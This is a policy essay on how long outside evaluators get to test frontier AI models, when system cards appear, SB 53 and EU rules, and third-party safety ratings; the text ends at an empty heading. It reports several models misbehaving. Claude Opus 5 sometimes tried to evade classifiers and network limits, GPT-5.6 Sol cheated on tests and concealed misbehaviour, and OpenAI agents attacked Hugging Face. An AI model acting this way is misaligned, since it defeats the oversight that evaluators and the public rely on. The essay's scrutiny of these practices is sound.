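In July 2026, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios) reported that some testers were again complaining of getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't identify the models. If testing time had already fallen to days in April 2025, a fall from weeks to days in 2026 would mean it had grown in between. METR's figures show such growth for one evaluator.

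The evidence therefore doesn't support a steady decline in testing time from months to days. Since late 2024, outside evaluators whose testing windows were published have rarely had more than three weeks, and half of the windows in the first table were a working week or less. However, Chen's list may not be typical, because it leaves out every model for which nobody disclosed a duration. Evaluators also have reasons to be discreet. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thought this was why the windows were short.

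### The European and American periods

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. An appendix says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and most methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluators, says the same period is often necessary for substantially new systems. The code's wording, as Chen quotes it, is softer than a requirement and allows exceptions by saying "most", although Charnock and colleagues at one point call the 20 days a requirement.

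Only GPT-5's testing window comes close to the EU period. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch on 7 August. Its evaluation took three weeks, and it isn't clear that it kept access until launch day. All five later windows in the first table were half of the EU period or less. This suggests that the industry normally allows much less time for testing than the code treats as normal. It doesn't prove that anyone broke the code, since some of those models were modest updates and other evaluators may have had longer.

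Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can choose to give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Thirty calendar days is about as long as 20 working days, but the American period is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days and stay within it. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

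A developer that uses the full 30 days may have to wait longer than that to release its model to the public. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that public release typically comes after trusted partners have had access. The order rules out mandatory licensing, however. The government's tests under the order concern cyberattacks, so a model could go through the whole process without anyone checking whether it helps people make biological weapons. The benchmarks are also classified, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how thorough the tests are.

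Longer tests would delay each model, but they wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 30 days, starting on day 0. With one week of testing, it releases models on days 7, 37 and 67. With four weeks, it releases them on days 28, 58 and 88. Customers get each model three weeks later, but the releases are still 30 days apart, because the developer keeps training the next model while evaluators test the last one.

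A developer that cuts its tests from four weeks to one brings its launches forward by three weeks and gains no more time after that. Shorter testing therefore can't explain why Anthropic's flagship releases came so much closer together between 2024 and early 2026, though it can matter a great deal for a single launch.

Testing is more likely to limit the pace of releases if evaluators can't test two models at once. In early 2026, Anthropic released a flagship model every 29 days. A team that spent the EU's 20 working days (28 calendar days) on each model would finish one evaluation a day before the next had to begin. Any illness, broken test or surprising result would then put the team behind schedule, and the company would have to hire more evaluators, delay the next release, or launch without the team's evaluation.

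### More efficient or less thorough

OpenAI's efficiency defence is correct if shorter testing still checks for the same dangers as longer testing did and is as likely to catch a fault in each.

Automation can shorten testing without reducing what it covers, but only up to a point. Suppose suitable tests for a new model take ten days to design and another ten to run. If automation makes the tests run ten times faster, the evaluation takes 11 days instead of 20 and covers just as much. But if the developer then allows only five days, evaluators run out of time halfway through designing the tests. They can repeat last year's tests many times and still miss whatever is new about the model. Charnock and colleagues describe roughly this problem. They write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and can often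 find only obvious weaknesses.

Repeating tests is worthwhile when a fault is rare. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to get into a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. The chance of seeing a fault at least once in n runs is

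1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance that it appears in any one run. If p is 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. A developer with automated tests can do that quickly. Outside testers may not be able to, because, as they told Axios, they often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. An automated test suite that makes a developer's own testing more efficient does little for them.

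Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in which the time available was too short. Apollo received the model 12 days before launch but decided to give no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. It had assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 with less than a week of access, but Opus 4.6 required more work. One reason may be that newer models are harder to test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already worried about whether Sonnet 4.5 showed little deception because it was honest or because it recognised the tests. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 anyway and was open about the missing assessment.

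METR had a similar difficulty measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, with two weeks of work, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. By June 2026, the same kind of measurement no longer gave a usable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR still judged the model unlikely to enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

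More time would have helped Apollo but wouldn't have solved every problem, because some of the missing tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

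Evaluators can make up for some lost testing days if developers give them deeper access to the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers needs fewer samples than one who sees only the answers. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which can reveal more in an hour than the answers would in a day. The number of testing days doesn't reflect these gains. But evaluators usually need extra time to use deeper access, so it can't fully replace testing time.

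The Financial Times' sources also described gaps in OpenAI's testing. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised data, for example about viruses. According to The Decoder, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly. That may be a fair defence of its choices, but it is separate from the efficiency defence, because automation doesn't explain why tests were left out.

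Some shorter testing windows probably did mean weaker tests. That alone doesn't show that safeguards led developers to test less, since the Financial Times' sources blamed competition from rivals. The nearest thing to evidence that they did is a remark in the Claude Opus 5 system card. When a model may have crossed a danger threshold but the safeguards for that threshold are already in place, Anthropic considers it less important to determine exactly whether the model has crossed it, and may discuss the question in less detail. For models that don't advance the frontier, the company may also skip laborious studies, such as experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

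This is reasonable if the safeguards work. There is little point in spending a month measuring how much a model knows about pathogens if a classifier will block the questions. But safety then depends much more on the classifier, and evaluators should spend some of the saved time attacking it. For Opus 5, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to defeat the cyber safeguards, and 10a Labs spent about 16. Trajectory Labs completed one of the forbidden tasks but found no new method that worked across tasks. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of one person's time, which is not much testing for the main safeguard on a model that AISI judged capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. Anthropic also tested the safeguards internally. Its remark doesn't show that it launched Opus 5 any sooner.

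### Moving the tests into training

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued on X that external release is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a longer testing window before release would not have prevented the attack.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol gives another reason to start testing earlier. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. A later model that appears to misbehave less could be more worrying, because it may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR considers it impossible to determine this with a traditional evaluation before release, because evaluators would need deep access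 to the company's internal systems. An extra twenty days with the finished model wouldn't give them that access.

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Under the four agreements that followed in November, METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research group Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. If all six work full time, they will do roughly 500 days of work, compared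 with 30 if the same team had one week before a launch.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Hobbhahn's argument is strong for models that might misbehave on their own, but weaker for misuse. A criminal can't use a model until the developer releases it or someone steals it, and developers usually add misuse classifiers near the end. Testers therefore have to attack those classifiers shortly before launch, while the developer can still fix them. Ticong describes how government researchers did this with Anthropic's earlier systems and the company changed its defences as a result. If AISI examines Mythos 5.1 only after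 its release, it may find the same weaknesses it would have found earlier, but users may also have found them by then.

Developers that test early are also testing a model that will change. A former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test unfinished versions, and the company replied that those versions were nearly identical to the final ones, which it couldn't say of a version from months earlier. Charnock and colleagues worry that a model may change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation. A developer that tests during training therefore still needs a final check, though perhaps a shorter one focused on what has changed. OpenAI now requires a safety review before it uses a model internally and another before it releases the model.

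Testing during training could make releases both faster and safer, because evaluators would find problems while the developer is still building the model instead of delaying a finished one. But this testing protects the public from a particular model only if the developer waits for the results before releasing it. Apollo signed its agreement the day before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so its four-month assessment can't have influenced that launch. If OpenAI keeps releasing a main model about every ten weeks and doesn't wait for Apollo, it will also launch the next one before Apollo reaches its final conclusions.

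## Whether system cards appear on launch day

Anyone can check whether a model's system card came out on launch day, whereas outsiders rarely learn how long evaluators had to test the model. A developer's leaders need the main test results before they approve a launch, so most of the material for the card should exist by then. If the card comes out weeks later, the company may have rushed, either by launching before it finished testing or by putting its staff onto the launch and leaving the write-up for afterwards.

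A company may publish a card late even though it finished its tests before launch. Suppose two developers each publish a card 23 days after launch. One finished testing a week before launch and waited for its lawyers to approve the text, while the other was still testing ten days after launch. The two cards could look identical unless they give the dates of the tests. The delay does some harm in both cases, because people are using the model before anyone outside the company can check its reasoning. When a developer releases a flagship every 29 days, as Anthropic did in early 2026, a card published 23 days after launch arrives six days before the next model.

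### The late cards of 2025

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet fully released. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted that the launch came without a card or even a brief account of attempts to break the model's safeguards. *We're in Deep Research*, a post that quotes him, argues that the launch went against the spirit of the commitments companies had made at the White House and in Seoul.

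OpenAI published the system card for deep research 23 days after it launched the tool to subscribers paying $200 a month. The card came out on the day OpenAI extended the tool to its $20 subscribers (Willison, 2025, *Deep research System Card*). In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had carried out rigorous safety testing before the first launch.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raises the same problem. Google released it on 25 March 2025 as an experimental version. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published a card, a week after a spokesperson had told the magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was coming. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager".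 A longer report followed in late June.

| Model | Launch in 2025 | Card | Gap | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | Testing came before the launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | Testing came before the launch; the first version was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | – | Not a frontier model |
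| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | August | About six weeks | None at launch |

The card dates for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the cards themselves, while the dates for Grok 4 are approximate. When Google updated the text of its Gemini card, it changed the date to 9 May, so anyone using that version would calculate a gap of 45 days instead of 22. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, seven cards for different Gemma models share one update date, so readers can't tell from those dates when each card first appeared.

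Google's practice was to publish technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI likewise decided for itself that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Companies that classify their own models this way also decide whether they have to publish a system card. Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone safety checks by AISI and other outside testers. That may be true, but those checks are a reason to trust the launch only if they took place before it.

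### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) removed much of this discretion when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every such developer to give basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

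Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A system card counts as the report if it contains all this.

The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer whose customers are using a model therefore can't avoid this definition just by calling the model experimental or limiting it to a few customers. The act also uses a computing threshold, rather than the company's own judgment, to determine what counts as a frontier model. But outsiders seldom know how much computing power went into a model, so they may still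 have to trust the developer about which models the act covers.

If the act had applied to Deep Research in February 2025, OpenAI could have complied by launching 23 days later, but it could also have kept its launch date by writing the card faster or publishing a shorter one. The penalties for breaking the act are also modest for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which could have tested the claims in the reports, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

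The EU's code of practice asks providers of the most capable models to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report around the time they put a model on the market, but the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers its duties in both the EU and California. OpenAI writes there that its European model reports are also its transparency reports for California, and that it publishes details in system cards or other documents at launch.

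OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A developer that released a stronger model every few weeks could use this exception almost indefinitely, so faster releases would reduce its duty to revisit reports on older models.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

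OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and published a system card with it. Within a week the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The group claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, and did not complain that the system card was late.

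OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the company's first launch treated as High for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models rated High for cybersecurity to have safeguards against their own misbehavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

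OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

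The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already outscored all others on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, backed by its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

OpenAI was cautious in choosing the rating but lenient in deciding what that rating required. It may always have intended this reading of its framework, but it published the reading with the launch, when a stricter one would have meant more work before release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. The Midas Project makes a strong case that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch.

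The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint, and no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. California acted against OpenAI later in the year over a separate matter, the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, and the state sued on 16 November. The caption of California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

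California's suit accuses OpenAI of haste. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

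A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would probably be harder to bring now. That complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has treated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 makes binding. The Preparedness Framework still matters legally to some extent, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

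### The cards of 2026

| Developer | Model | Launch in 2026 | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | With the launch |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Preview in June, full release in July | One for each; exact days unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September, revised 9 September |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | Dated "February 2026", with no day |
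| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Published; exact day unconfirmed |

OpenAI probably publishes system cards late less often than it used to. It released two of its cards with their models, and the GPT-5.6 preview had its own card, whereas Google in 2025 waited until a model had left the experimental stage to publish its card. The Midas Project has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 this year, but its reported complaints are about missing safeguards and risk tiers, not late cards.

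Whether other developers publish system cards on launch day is less clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) card gives only the month, which is too coarse to show a delay of days or weeks. Deep Research and its card, for example, both came out in February 2025, though the card came later. The card dates for xAI's and Meta's 2026 models are also unconfirmed, which is a serious gap because xAI had the longest delay of 2025.

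### Reading a punctual card

Once the law fixes the date, careful and hurried developers will both publish their system cards on time, so publication on launch day is little evidence of whether a launch was rushed. If competition is rushing launches, the effects are more likely to appear in the card's contents. The GPT-6 Astra card shows what to look for.

One useful figure is the number of days between the last reported test and the launch. METR's work on o1-preview ended three days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to respond to any bad result. A short gap isn't always bad, since the developer may have kept testing until the launch, and a long gap may mean that it tested an old version.

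OpenAI warned of Astra's possible Critical cyber capability 27 days before the launch and spent part of that time strengthening its safeguards. Tests run before the safeguards were finished would have missed the final changes, so the most important date is when testers last attacked the finished version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave. OpenAI later added an explanation of how this test relates to the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI designed the test after it announced the attack on 21 July, it had about six weeks to build and run it and study the results. That would be a fairly quick response to a new danger, but it is more time than most outside evaluators get to test a whole model.

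A reader should also check whether evaluators tested the version that customers received. In the revised Astra card, OpenAI identifies which of its alignment tests it built after training. This helps because the model can't have learned to pass those tests during training, and because they must have been run on a model that had already been trained.

Evaluators should switch off the product's classifiers and other controls when testing whether the model deceives people, but switch them on, preferably in their final form, when testing whether a criminal could misuse the product.

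Missing evaluations can be harder to spot, and the best way to find them is to compare the card with what the developer promised. The Midas Project did this in September and found that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra as described in its Frontier Governance Framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

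OpenAI said that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In the newer framework, OpenAI promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines none for manipulation, and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The missing tiers alone may therefore not violate the act.

But the act does require a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it carries out under its framework, and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under that framework, it should have published a summary by launch day. If it didn't assess this risk, it may have failed to follow the framework. OpenAI's best defence is probably that the card's long discussion of alignment serves as that summary.

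That discussion is still less useful than a rating. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to state whether Astra could do this. Instead, readers of the card have to infer it from separate findings about monitoring and the model's ability to recognise tests.

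Comparisons with an earlier model can also hide what a system card leaves out. In its summary of the card, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. Astra is also better at cyberattacks, so it could be safer on each request and still do more harm when a safeguard fails. A developer that releases a more capable model could offset a safety gain in this way, and a table of improved refusal rates wouldn't show it.

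Finally, a system card published on launch day may be incomplete. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised Astra's alignment section. It changed the substance of a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Customers would have benefited from that warning on launch day. Still, OpenAI recorded the changes in a public log, and a company that never corrects its cards isn't necessarily more careful. Revisions suggest haste mainly when they add results or serious limitations that the developer already knew about at launch.

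Readers can't learn much from system cards about models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with such models. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it exempts those summaries from the state's public records law.

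## What outside ratings of AI developers can show

Developers write their own system cards, but several outside groups grade each company on how well it manages risk. If these grades showed which developers had improved their safeguards, and when, researchers could check whether those developers then released models faster.

### How the main ratings work

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models and whether it protects employees who report safety problems. Most of the evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. Five companies also answered a questionnaire.

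Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. One of them, Robert Trager, helped develop the safety-performance tradeoff model. Each expert graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results into an overall score. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

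In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The table shows the three later editions, starting with the July 2025 scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

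| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
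| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean little. In July 2026, OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage of the institute's report lists its grade as a C+. DeepSeek rose from an F to a D and fell back to an F within a year. The July 2026 edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, and Trager was new to the panel.

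SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, grades companies on a narrower set of practices. Its first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that xAI scored 0, Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Anthropic came first. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of its method, no company came close to a score above 4, which SaferAI counts as strong.

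SaferAI later switched to percentages. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few firm commitments. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

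Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, but the ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas, though its own experts choose the grades.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose first two editions appeared in October 2023 and May 2024, measures only how much developers disclose about their models. A company could score very well by publishing full details of a dangerous model.

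### Why a better grade can hide offsetting

In a rating, full offsetting would appear as a developer whose safeguards score rises while its releases speed up and its overall risk does not fall. Suppose a developer's safeguards remove half of the harm from each release, and it improves them until they remove 70%. Because of this, it goes from four releases a year to six, and each new model would be 20% more dangerous than the old ones if it had no safeguards. If r is the expected harm of an old model without safeguards, then

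- before the improvement, total harm is 4 × r × 0.5 = 2r;
- with better safeguards and the old plans, it is 4 × r × 0.3 = 1.2r;
- with better safeguards and the new plans, it is 6 × 1.2r × 0.3 = 2.16r.

The developer has offset the whole safety gain, leaving overall risk slightly higher than before. But a rater who looks only at the safeguards would see an improvement from 50% to 70% and give the company a better grade.

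Existing raters rarely measure even the 70%. Stelling and colleagues examine what the frameworks commit companies to do, not how much harm the resulting safeguards prevent. The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for how often or how soon a company releases models. Ten of its 37 indicators concern sharing information, and one of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. In December 2025, the institute's reviewers noted a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

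One of the institute's six areas, Current Harms, covers outcomes. It includes several safety benchmarks, which test how a model answers a fixed set of prompts. Benchmark results don't depend on how many people use the model, so they can't measure total harm. The area also has little effect on the overall score, since a company that drops from a B to a C there loses only 0.17 points.

OpenAI had that drop between July 2025 and July 2026, while its overall score rose and its grade for safety frameworks went from C to C+. Google DeepMind's framework grade also rose, from D+ to C, while its Current Harms grade fell from C+ to C. Current Harms now includes incidents and military use, so the grades could have fallen without the models becoming any more harmful. Neither company sped up noticeably in 2026, counting every launch date. Both facts weaken the case for offsetting, though the combination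 of better policies and worse outcomes looks a bit like it.

Anthropic's framework grade rose from C to B− over the same year, even though the company had weakened its pledge to pause development. One of the experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they also found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But they judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed among the nine companies. A single grade combines the two judgements, so a company can weaken its main restraint on speed and still get a better grade.

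Faster releases also leave more models ungraded. The institute publishes two editions a year and examines one main model per company. A developer that launches a model every 35 days launches about five between editions. The July 2026 grades for OpenAI, for example, are based largely on GPT-5.5 and on evidence from before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Comparing grades with release gaps

The table compares the institute's scores with the average time between releases for the five graded companies that have averages for both 2025 and 2026. The averages use every launch date in Epoch's data.

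| Developer | Score, July 2026 | Change in a year | Average gap in 2026 (days) | Change from 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | +0.02 | 35 | −31 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | +0.18 | 35 | −1 |
| Google | 2.01 | +0.25 | 40 | +9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | −0.58 | 82 | +12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | +0.10 | 85 | +17 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between high scores and short gaps is 0.97. It is below 1 only because Anthropic and OpenAI are tied. Random orderings of five companies would match this well about once in 60 tries.

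The result is still weak evidence because it covers only five companies. Adding Meta, which scored 1.32, raises the correlation to 0.99 if its gaps between releases are counted only from April 2026, but lowers it to 0.81 if its year without a launch is included. The five companies also fall into two groups, with three releasing models every five or six weeks and two about every twelve. Anything that separates these two groups would produce nearly the same correlation.

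The three leaders may release more often because better safeguards make them more willing to, which would be offsetting. Money could also explain the difference, since a rich company can afford both frequent launches and a large safety team. So could a habit of disclosure, because raters depend on published evidence and every launch with a detailed system card gives them more of it. Frequent releases may therefore improve a company's grade, instead of better safeguards leading to more releases. The correlation does count against the simple view that safety requirements delay releases, since better-rated developers would then be slower. But requirements could still be slowing the leaders down while their greater resources keep them ahead.

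Changes over time are a better test of offsetting, and the pattern almost disappears when they are compared. The correlation between a rising score and a shrinking gap is 0.1, or −0.5 if the change in the gap is measured as a percentage. Anthropic sped up by far the most though its score hardly moved, and Google's releases slowed down though its score rose the most. This fits the competition view's prediction of no steady link between ratings and speed. However, a real link could easily go undetected with only five companies and scores that depend partly on changes in method.

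### Defences and objections

Raters mostly defend their work as a way to put pressure on companies, and don't claim to measure total risk. In its summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that making practices visible and comparable gives companies a reputation to protect. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which checked companies against 42 recommended policies, hoped to encourage a "race to the top". Campos told a reporter covering SaferAI's first ratings that they fill a gap until governments do their own assessments.

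Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire for the December 2025 edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this a win for transparency. Meta has since published a fuller safety framework and risen from sixth place to fourth, though new laws in California and Europe may explain the framework better than a desire for better ratings. However, xAI stopped answering the questionnaire in 2026, and four of the best-rated companies weakened their pause commitments while the institute was grading them. Concern for their reputation evidently wasn't enough to preserve the commitments that matter most for release dates.

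Mistral objected publicly to coming last, saying that the institute's framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so it can't monitor users or limit their access as Anthropic can. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't make the models safe, because users can also remove any safeguards the models come with. Tegmark answered that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about its questionnaire and got no response.

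A low grade for safety practices doesn't necessarily mean high risk. A company with an F and a weak model may endanger fewer people than one with a C+ and the most capable model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

Companies also supply most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and that it can't always tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. None of the nine companies reported paying independent experts to check its internal safety evaluations.

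### What raters would have to record

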